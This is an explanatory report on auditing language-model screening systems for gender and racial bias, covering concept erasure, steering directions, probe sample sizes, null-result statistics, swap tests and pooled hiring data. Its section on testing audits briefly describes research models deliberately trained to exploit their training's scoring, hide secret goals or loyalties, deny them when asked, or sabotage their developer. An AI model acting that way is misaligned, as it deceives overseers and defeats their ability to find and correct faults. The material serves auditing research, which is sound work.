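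In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what LEACE leaves behind in four image models. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from the models' activations for photographs of faces. On the photographs used to fit the edit, linear probes always had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The proof guarantees this result, so an auditor who used only this test would have learned nothing new about the repair. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86–0.90.

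### Equal averages and equally qualified applicants

LEACE equalises group averages over the whole population, which causes a further problem when the protected attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 60% of male applicants are qualified but only 40% of female applicants, and a linear score gives qualified applicants one point more than unqualified ones. If men and women with the same qualifications had the same score, the men's average would be 0.2 points higher. Erasure makes the two averages equal, so women end up scoring 0.2 points higher than men with the same qualifications.

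A useful linear score can avoid this shift only by separating qualified from unqualified applicants better in one group than in the other, which is also unequal treatment. He and colleagues proved more generally that when the attribute and the task are associated, no edit can equalise both the overall averages and the averages among equally qualified people while keeping a linear signal for the task. Which averages the engineers should equalise depends on the fairness standard.

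The same study found this conflict in chest X-rays. The aim was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, but keep information about whether the patient had a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one.

The tube was also still detectable. Among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help predict the tube, the best probes found it with an AUC of 0.77. Across all patients the AUC was 0.80, but the diagnosis could account for that result, since it gives 0.89 on its own.

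Belrose and colleagues tested how erasure with LEACE affected bias in a linear classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession, combined across professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, about four-fifths of its original size. A company that retrains its screening model after a repair could undo much of the benefit in the same way.

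### An easy benchmark

These biographies come from Bias in Bios, a standard dataset for testing methods that remove gender bias. In one common version, every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can learn gender instead of profession. In the test data, gender no longer predicts profession.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on the activations of Pythia 70M, a tiny language model, and it scored 63% on the test. Ablating 55 SAE features they judged irrelevant to profession raised the score to about 88%, and further training raised it to 93%.

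However, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training gives a similar result without looking for any features. This method gives 93.7% with activations from an early layer, or 86.5% with activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues used. Ablating only ten latents from just after the model's input, where activations still represent individual words, gives 85.6%.

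The benchmark is too easy to show whether their method is good or bad, because a method can succeed on it just by suppressing gendered words. A real screening model may also infer gender from someone's career or education, and success on this benchmark is weak evidence that a repair would deal with that.

### Is the direction specific to bias?

The disparity can shrink after engineers remove a direction even if that direction didn't cause it, because an edit can lower a bias score for other reasons.

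In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, including social stereotyping and a tendency to choose the first option in a list. They computed a direction for each family from differences of means and subtracted it while the model ran. At the best settings, this reduced bias scores by 26–32%.

They then repeated the experiment with 100 random directions, and with directions at right angles to the learned ones. In all eight combinations of model and bias family, the learned direction's effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of either control. Directions learned for one family also worked about as well on the others.

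Huang and colleagues still believe that their learned directions capture something about bias, because these reduced bias by 1.6% more overall than random directions did. But the random directions had the larger average effect in three of the eight combinations. With 50 test questions per family, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for the learned directions.

General disruption is a plausible explanation. The comparison with random directions used a steering strength of 1.5, and in preliminary tests, strengths of 1 or more reduced the models' accuracy on ten easy factual questions to zero.

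A direction can also have a specific effect that isn't an effect on bias. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a widely used test of stereotyping. Each question offers two people or groups and an "unknown" option, which is the correct answer when the text is ambiguous. The score for ambiguous questions is

score = c(2p − 1)

where c is the share of questions on which the model picks a group and p is the share of those picks that match the stereotype. If a model picks a group 90% of the time and 60% of its picks are stereotyped, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If steering makes it pick a group only 45% of the time, its score halves to 0.09, even though its picks are just as stereotyped as before.

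In Qwen 2.5 7B, subtracting a stereotype direction lowered this score in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. On questions where the text settles the answer, BBQ uses a score that ignores "unknown" answers. That score fell in only eight categories, by 0.020 on average. In a sample of 1,500 of these questions, the model switched to "unknown" on 20.8%, although "unknown" was wrong. On questions about religion, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

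Li and colleagues compared the learned direction with a random direction of the same length in one category. The random direction had almost no effect, so general disruption can't explain these results. But the learned direction mainly changed whether the model answered.

The experiment was deliberately severe. It subtracted eight times each activation's projection on the direction, while ordinary ablation subtracts it once. The problem is also far from universal. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ambiguous score did not fall, while the other score fell in all six categories tested. Changes in how often the model answered explained more than half of the change in stereotyped answers in only 17% of 99 configurations.

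A hiring audit could run into a similar problem. Nguyen and Tan's edit made the model reject nearly everyone when the profiles were bulleted, and an edit that does this also closes the gap.

### Bias directions in models used as judges

Some directions pass these controls. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that rate answers from 1 to 10. They added cues that should not affect the rating, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open models, they found directions along which these cues moved the activations.

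Adding such a direction lowered the ratings of answers without the cue, and subtracting it largely restored the ratings of answers with the cue. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid ratings. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. A direction for a different cue had 40–50% of the effect, so each direction was partly specific to its cue.

*CogBias* tested only whether subtracting a direction reduced bias, but general damage to a model can also reduce bias. Damage is a much less likely explanation when adding the same direction also reproduces the bias. But some directions may work only one way. Tripathy and Buckmann found in their mortgage study that the push that turned approvals for White names into denials had much less effect in reverse. An auditor who tried only the reverse push could have wrongly dismissed the direction.

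*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also reports directions for sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and similar biases. These directions outperformed random ones by a factor of 4 to 31, but steering along them recovered only 7–20% of the answers that a cue had changed. A direction can therefore be specific to a bias and still account for only part of it.

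Xu and colleagues likewise claim only that their directions are sufficient to change ratings, not that cues act only through them. They also estimated the directions from cases where the cue had clearly changed the rating, which makes a direction easier to find. Most of the cues were features such as an answer's length, tone or source. Only one concerned the author's social identity, and the paper's example of a negative identity is "an extremist". These results are good evidence that bias directions can exist, but weaker evidence that removing a race or gender direction would fix a hiring model.

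### What a clean re-test supports

If the auditor's second search finds nothing, the signal the engineers removed is no longer available to that kind of probe at that layer. The result is stronger evidence if the auditor uses new CVs, because the repair may guarantee that a probe fails on the CVs used to make it. Finding nothing with a non-linear probe, or in later layers while the edit is running, would broaden the claim. None of these tests measures how the model treats applicants.

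To find out whether the edit removed the bias, the auditor has to measure the disparity in the outputs again, as Karvonen and Marks did after editing hiring models. Suppose the screening model invited 20% of men and 15% of women to interview before the edit. Afterwards, it might invite 18% of both, or nobody at all. It might also still invite 20% and 15%, because a later layer infers gender from something else in the CV. A linear probe at the edited layer could have an AUC of exactly 0.5 in all three cases. The auditor also needs to look at each group's interview rate, not just the gap between them, because the gap is zero both when the model invites 18% of each group and when it invites nobody.

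## How much does a null result prove?

A search that sometimes misses bias can still provide evidence when it finds nothing. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the search's detection rate, the chance that it finds a bias of a stated size when the model has one. The false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports a bias in a model that has none, matters less. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the probability of bias before the search to give the probability after it.

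### Updating on a null result

Write p for the probability of bias before the search, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. After a null result, the probability of bias is

P(bias | null) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the auditor counts the screening model as biased if its interview rates for men and women differ by at least 5 percentage points, and puts the probability of this at 50%. The search detects 60% of such biases and raises a false alarm for 10% of unbiased models. Among 100 biased and 100 unbiased models, it would find nothing in 40 of the biased ones and 90 of the unbiased ones. So 40 of the 130 null results come from biased models, and a null result lowers the probability of bias from 50% to about 31%.

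The null result multiplies the odds of bias by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.44 here, whatever the auditor's initial estimate. An auditor who started with an 80% probability of bias, perhaps because similar models had shown gaps, would end at 64%. If the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, the factor is 1 and the null result does not change the odds. This could happen when the dictionary being searched has no latent for gender, because the search would report a gender bias only by accident, equally often for biased and unbiased models.

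Reducing false alarms does little to strengthen a null result. With no false alarms, the auditor in the example would still put the chance of bias at 29%. For a null result to lower that chance from 50% to 5% with a 10% false-alarm rate, the search would need to detect about 95% of biases.

Repeating the search may not help either. A second null result from an independent search would lower the probability from 31% to about 16%. But suppose the detection rate is 60% because the search finds every bias that runs through a gender direction and misses every bias that runs through a proxy. A second search of the same kind would then give the same result for every model, and the probability would stay at 31%.

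### How many texts a probe needs

Statistical theory can give a detection rate for a linear probe. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Both tests used the same models, so the drop reflects the text and the sample rather than the amount of bias.

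Their theory assumes that a share α of the texts carry a marker. The activations for these texts form two clusters, one for each group, whose centres are a distance s apart, measured in units of the spread within a cluster. The other texts are neutral. Each still has a label, such as the applicant's gender, but its activation lies around the midpoint and gives no clue to that label. The best achievable AUC is then

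AUC_max = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUC compares one random text from each group, so the three terms cover the cases where both texts have a marker, only one does, or neither does. With a separation of 8, the probe ranks almost every pair correctly if both texts have a marker and 99.8% of pairs if one does, but it can only guess if neither does. The best AUC is therefore 0.754 when 30% of texts carry a marker and 0.549 when 5% do.

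An auditor needs enough texts to tell these values from 0.5. If the probe knows nothing and the two groups are equally common, the AUC measured on n held-out texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the signal), the budget is

n ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)² / [3(AUC_max − 0.5)²]

This gives about 32 held-out texts if 30% carry a marker and about 875 if 5% do. Hai and Li also give a shorter formula, but it assumes a small separation. Here it would give about 5 and 162 texts, which is far too few.

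Low shares of marked text do occur in practice. Few of the discharge summaries in Ahsan and Wallace's study mentioned race, for example. Several ordinary complications increase the budget further:

| Situation | Texts needed if 30% carry a marker | Texts needed if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of 8, one test on held-out texts | 32 | 875 |
| Same, but with cross-validated scores | 63 | 1,715 |
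| Same, but corrected for testing 24 layers | 71 | 1,945 |
| Separation of 2.8, one test on held-out texts | 60 | 1,850 |

Cross-validation, which reuses the same texts for training and testing in turn, makes the AUC vary more than the simple theory predicts, so Hai and Li recommend nearly doubling the budget. The correction for testing 24 layers divides the 5% significance level by 24. Without it, sets of 24 tests on pure noise produced at least one false alarm 83–95% of the time. The separation of 2.8 is realistic, because gender in Qwen2.5-7B had a separation of 8.3 with sentences built from templates but only 2.8 after another model paraphrased them.

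These budgets are minimums because they assume the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed a share of marked texts about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. More flexible probes did not generally help. With 300 texts, small neural networks and another non-linear method usually did worse than linear probes because they need more data to train.

Texts without explicit gender markers can still carry information about gender. Hai and Li applied probes trained on sentences with gender markers to sentences that mentioned only an occupation. The probes' scores distinguished stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who counts only explicit markers may therefore underestimate how much information about gender the texts contain, which makes a null result harder to interpret.

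If the sample is below the budget, a null result mostly reflects the small sample. If it is above the budget, a null result is good evidence that the model doesn't encode gender, but the 80% chance of detection applies to encoded gender, not to unfair decisions. A model can encode gender without using it, or reject women through a proxy without encoding gender. Hai and Li say that their results concern representations, not harm. The Bayes calculation requires a detection rate for biased decisions, so the auditor must get that rate some other way.

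### Testing the audit on planted behaviours

No formula gives the error rates of a whole audit, because people choose the attributes, layers and methods and then interpret the results. The auditor has to test the audit on models where the answer is already known. A positive control does this for a single effect, as when Alam silenced the reversed set of heads and confirmed that the code could register a change. Estimating the audit's detection rate takes many models with known biases, along with models without them to estimate its false-alarm rate. The auditors should not know which models have the biases.

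Most experiments of this kind have planted hidden goals or odd habits instead of demographic bias. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game on hidden objectives, researchers trained a model to exploit the scoring system used in its training and to keep this goal secret. Teams who did not know the goal then tried to find it, and SAEs were among the available techniques. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

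People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on other models. A different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to check the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

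*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, but no race or gender bias. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

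With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised success to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on average. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models' answers included false admissions of faults.

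The target model's training affected success as much as the tools did. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. If these were the detection rates of an audit with a 10% false-alarm rate, a null result would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 35% for the easiest kind and to 46% for the hardest. An auditor who doesn't know which kind the screening model resembles can't tell which figure applies. *AuditBench* doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to guess.

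In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two benign models. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. An audit that detects only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would clear both about as often.

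Researchers also need to check that a test model shows the behaviour planted in it. *AuditBench* includes versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before using them as tests. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If a model barely shows the behaviour, an audit that finds nothing may not have missed anything, and counting it as a miss makes the detection rate look too low.

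### Planted demographic biases

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the test closest to a bias audit in *How to train your model organism*. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients, regardless of the clinical evidence. They kept 163 versions that chose the biased answer often for patients in the relevant group and much less often for others. For the race bias, a version had to choose the biased answer at least 60% of the time for Asian patients and at most 30% of the time for other patients.

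The auditor was another language model, which knew only that the target answered medical questions and might be biased. It saw ten of the target's answers, then had up to 15 turns in which it could write its own clinical cases. In some runs it could also use steering towards honesty, SAE latents, or a tool that translates activations into related words. A judge scored its conclusion from 1 to 5 against a description of the planted bias.

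The auditor was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. In one age-biased model, steering produced an answer about lithium, a drug not mentioned in the case. The auditor spent a whole run pursuing a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and none of its runs with steering tested the patient's age.

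The difference in the auditor's success between biases seems to depend largely on whether the model reveals its reasons. When the models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% of the time and age only 9% of the time. Across models, this share was strongly correlated with the auditor's success without internal tools (0.79). The auditor's scores measure how well it described the bias, so they can't be used directly as detection rates in Bayes' rule. But they show that one audit can have quite different chances of finding different biases in the same base model, so a high detection rate for race would be a poor guide to the rate for age.

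### Do planted behaviours resemble natural bias?

A detection rate from planted behaviours applies to the screening model only if any bias in that model would be about as hard to find. Natural bias is probably harder to find. The clinical models chose the low dose for at least 60% of Asian patients, up from about 26% before training, whereas natural gaps in hiring decisions are often only a few percentage points. The planted race bias also appeared in most of the models' written reasoning, but in their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks found no explanation that cited race or gender. In this respect, natural hiring bias looks more like the age bias, which the auditor was worst at finding.

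Training can also leave clues that a natural bias would lack. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents that present a false fact as surprising. An auditor could often find the fact just by asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the method used to train a habit into a model affects whether tools can find it. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy averaged 41% across all the trained models, but only 11% on those where the habit had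 been mixed into a normal stage of training. That method is closer to how a natural bias would arise.

The researchers also trained new models to imitate the outputs of these models, and the oracle's accuracy on the imitators averaged 16%. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. SAEs gave too little valid signal for the main comparison. The most successful searches usually compared the altered model with the original, but the auditor of a screening model has no unbiased original to compare it with.

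Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural bias in some ways. The *AuditBench* models were trained to deny their behaviour, whereas an ordinary hiring model has probably had no training to hide a preference for men. Race and gender are also obvious things to check, while few auditors would think to look for a hidden preference for inanimate objects. On balance, success rates from planted behaviours seem more likely to overstate than understate the chance of finding a small natural bias, but nobody has measured by how much.

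The auditor could get a more relevant detection rate by planting gaps of about 5 points in copies of the screening model itself, using several methods, and mixing them with copies that have no planted gap. Even then, a small trial would leave the rate uncertain. If the search found 12 of 20 planted biases, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a null result could then lower the probability of bias from 50% to somewhere between 17% and 42%.

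### No significant difference or a small difference?

Ablation tests and comparisons of interview rates can also produce null results, often reported as "no statistically significant difference." This means the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they may also be compatible with a large difference.

Suppose the screening model invites 180 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women. The gap is 1 percentage point, and its standard error is

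SE = √[r(A)(1 − r(A))/n(A) + r(B)(1 − r(B))/n(B)]

where r is a group's interview rate and n its number of applicants. This comes to 1.7 points, so the gap is nowhere near significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the model could easily be favouring men by 3 points.

To show that a gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a tolerance Δ, the largest gap that the fairness standard allows. The test then starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is outside the tolerance, and asks whether the data can rule this out in both directions:

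- The gap is Δ or more.
- The gap is −Δ or less.

If the auditor can reject both statements at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. With a tolerance of 2 points, the audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 women fails. With 20,000 of each and the same interview rates, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points and the audit passes. This gap is also statistically significant, so a difference can be real and still fall within the tolerance.

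For pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, the standard error depends on how many decisions change:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

For the pairs that Gao and colleagues ran through GPT-5.4-mini, the 90% interval for the average gap is −0.43 to 0.15 points if the pairs are independent, which shows that the gap is less than half a point in either direction. An audit of 100 pairs with four changed decisions in each direction would find a gap of zero, but its 90% interval would run from −4.7 to 4.7 points. If 7.4% of decisions change, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini, and the true gap is zero, an auditor needs about 6,340 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 1 point in either direction.

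The same reasoning applies when the auditor removes a direction and the gap barely moves. If the gap shrinks by 0.2 points with an interval from −2 to 2.4, the direction could still account for 2 points of the gap. The auditor can dismiss the direction only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

Sometimes an audit finds no events at all. Suppose the auditor changes the name on n CVs and no decision changes. If the true flip rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

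q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If changing the name on 300 CVs never changes the model's decision, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such changes happen in fewer than about 1% of cases. With 30 CVs, the limit is about 10%. These limits assume independent trials on CVs drawn from the applicants the model will see. Thirty name changes on each of ten CVs are not 300 independent trials, because a CV far above the cut-off will get a yes under any name.

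An auditor who searches 16,000 latents and finds no bias feature cannot conclude that the chance of bias is below 3 in 16,000. That bound would require 16,000 independent chances to observe the same bias, but the latents are all parts of one search, which could miss the bias entirely.

If an audit finds all 20 biases planted in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a null result can lower the probability of bias from 50% to 5% only if the miss rate is below about 4.7%. To show a miss rate that low with 95% confidence, the audit would have to find about 62 planted biases without missing any.

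### Interpretability as evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors would lose valuable information if these requirements led them to measure only a model's decisions and ignore its internals. Two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Knowing the mechanism could help developers repair a known fault, detect a faulty reason behind an acceptable answer, or predict failures that no test has yet covered. But Lee and colleagues think interpretability can do this only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

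A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor" shows how hard it can be to identify a bias. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron determines the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Both explanations predict the same translation for any sentence like those in the training data, but they can be separated with a sentence about a female doctor, for which they predict different translations.

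A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. "Neutralising this gender direction changes the interview gap by less than 1 point for these applicants" is falsifiable, and an equivalence test can check it. It is hardly possible to falsify "This model has no bias feature", because after any failed search the feature could still be somewhere else. A result is reproducible if other runs and small changes to the method lead to the same mechanism. To check whether a null result is reproducible, the auditor could repeat the search with SAEs from different training runs. A predictive claim is about what will happen on inputs the auditor has not yet tried, for instance that the gap will stay within 2 points when the company adds a description of its culture to the prompt.

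Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods and find that none meets all three conditions. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate SAEs as not reproducible, which is consistent with the differences Paulo and Belrose measured between training runs.

The auditor has to check such predictions by measuring decisions, so the advantage of an internal search would be in suggesting which decisions to measure. In one *AuditBench* case, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But a tool that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. So far, the evidence that internal searches can suggest useful tests is stronger than the evidence that they find biases other methods would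 miss.

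## Can tests of a model's behaviour settle the question?

An auditor could avoid most of these problems by testing only the model's decisions, which are what affect applicants. If the screening model invites 20% of men but only 15% of equally qualified women, the auditor has found a disparity and doesn't need a feature to confirm it. The test works whether the model relies on a gender direction, a proxy or 20 small traits. It also works on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't see.

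Finding a disparity that the fairness standard rules out therefore settles the question, but finding none is much less decisive because the result covers only the inputs the auditor tried. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) showed how much the choice of inputs can matter. Four older models answered about 95% of the questions in a bias benchmark correctly. The researchers then varied the wording and kept the versions that misled at least one of three of the models. Average accuracy on the new questions was 57.5%. This selection was bound to lower the scores of those three models, but the fourth, which was not used to select questions, also scored only 68.9%. Some of the new errors were the same for both groups, so they probably reflect general unreliability rather than bias.

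### Disparities that pooling hides

A test can also miss a disparity because of how the auditor combines the results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, whose algorithms are not language models. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model trained on the play of at least 50 current employees classifies each applicant as recommended or not.

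The researchers looked for adverse impact, a warning sign in US employment law. A group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, so the models passed this test.

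When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If the algorithms had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in these positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The disparities arose even though the games contain no overt demographic information and the vendor tries to remove bias from every model.

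A small example shows how pooling can hide a disparity:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Both positions fall below the 80% standard, but the combined figures seem to favour Black applicants, because most of them applied for the position with the higher recommendation rate. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Even partial pooling can hide a problem. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by type of occupation, adverse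 impact disappeared in every group except architecture and engineering.

The disadvantage of separating positions is that each has fewer applicants. If a model recommends 58% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.8 is statistically significant only with at least about 143 applicants in each group. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, and correcting for them reduced the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The researchers think they underestimated the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

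An audit that examines one position at a time can miss a different problem, which is that some applicants are rejected by every employer they apply to. Finding these applicants requires following the same people from one employer to the next. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. This isn't necessarily bias as defined here, since the people rejected could come from any group.

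### What a swap test measures

Comparing two versions of the same CV avoids the problem that different groups apply for different jobs. But a model may respond to the change in wording rather than to the attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it gave a different answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

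They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they did this for an earlier study of medical decisions, most of the apparent effects of gender and writing style disappeared, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect small biases, and it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

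Swap tests can also underestimate bias. If changing the name lowers a candidate's chance of a yes from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes and the flip rate doesn't change. The same shift could keep a weaker candidate from getting an interview. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the model's probabilities detect such effects much better than flip rates do.

Developers can also train a model to do well on swap tests. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a training method that equalises a model's expected rewards across pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details. This is a reasonable way to reduce bias, but it makes similar swap tests less informative. The training may have removed the model's response to names without changing how it treats career breaks or women's colleges.

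### A steering audit

Changing one word may signal gender too weakly to show how strongly a model responds to it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) therefore change the attribute inside the model. They decide which attributes should not affect a decision, remove explicit mentions of them from the test cases, and steer the model along a direction for each attribute.

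To find a gender direction, they use sentences that reflect common gender stereotypes. For race, they use sentences in African American English and White mainstream English. Their method resembles a difference of means, but it gives more weight to sentences that the model itself associates strongly with one group, and it measures activations relative to the average for neutral sentences. They then edit each activation h as follows:

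h′ = h − ((h − h₀)·u)u + λv

Here h₀ is the average activation for neutral sentences, u is the direction scaled to length one, and v is the same direction with a different scaling. The first part of the edit moves every case to the same neutral point, and the second part then moves it towards one group or the other, depending on λ. The scaling of v is meant to make the range of λ from −1 to 1 match the range of gender or racial associations that the model shows on a separate set of sentences.

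Cyberey and colleagues run each case with 11 values of λ and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the share of loan applicants rated as bad risks falls from 35% at λ = −1 to 25% at λ = 1, the score is −5 percentage points. The model passes if the score is close enough to zero.

They tested the method on four tasks:

- **Judicial decisions:** The model convicts or acquits a defendant, or chooses between life in prison and the death penalty, based only on something the defendant said.
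- **Credit scoring:** The model rates 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks.
- **University admissions:** The model considers an applicant's name, grades, activities and recommendation letters.
- **Medical questions:** The model answers exam questions about patients, and the auditors compare its accuracy across groups.

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some were specialised in law, finance or medicine. On admissions and medical questions, steering and ordinary input tests both showed little bias, usually less than 1 point. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering does not show bias everywhere.

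The two methods often disagreed on the other tasks. The table shows four of the results in percentage points. For credit, a negative number means the model rates men as bad risks more often than women. For convictions, a positive number means it convicts Black defendants more often than White ones.

| Model and decision | First input test | Second input test | Steering | Steering with another direction |
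|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, credit | −0.7 (stated gender) | −4.3 (names) | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Finance model, credit | 1.1 (stated gender) | −1.8 (names) | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, convictions | −1.4 (dialect) | −14.4 (stated race) | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Legal model, convictions | 2.9 (dialect) | −14.7 (stated race) | 19.7 | 4.6 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would conclude that Llama treats male and female loan applicants almost equally, but steering suggests a substantial bias against men. To check whether this bias is real, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. They used US birth records to find the share of girls among babies given each name. With the most strongly gendered names, the gap in Llama's ratings was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. For the finance model, the test with names showed a gap in the opposite direction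 from the first input test, in agreement with steering.

An ordinary test with different inputs later found the same bias in credit scoring, which is good evidence that the bias steering pointed to is real. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the names. When the researchers included slightly less gendered names, Llama's gap shrank to 1.3 points.

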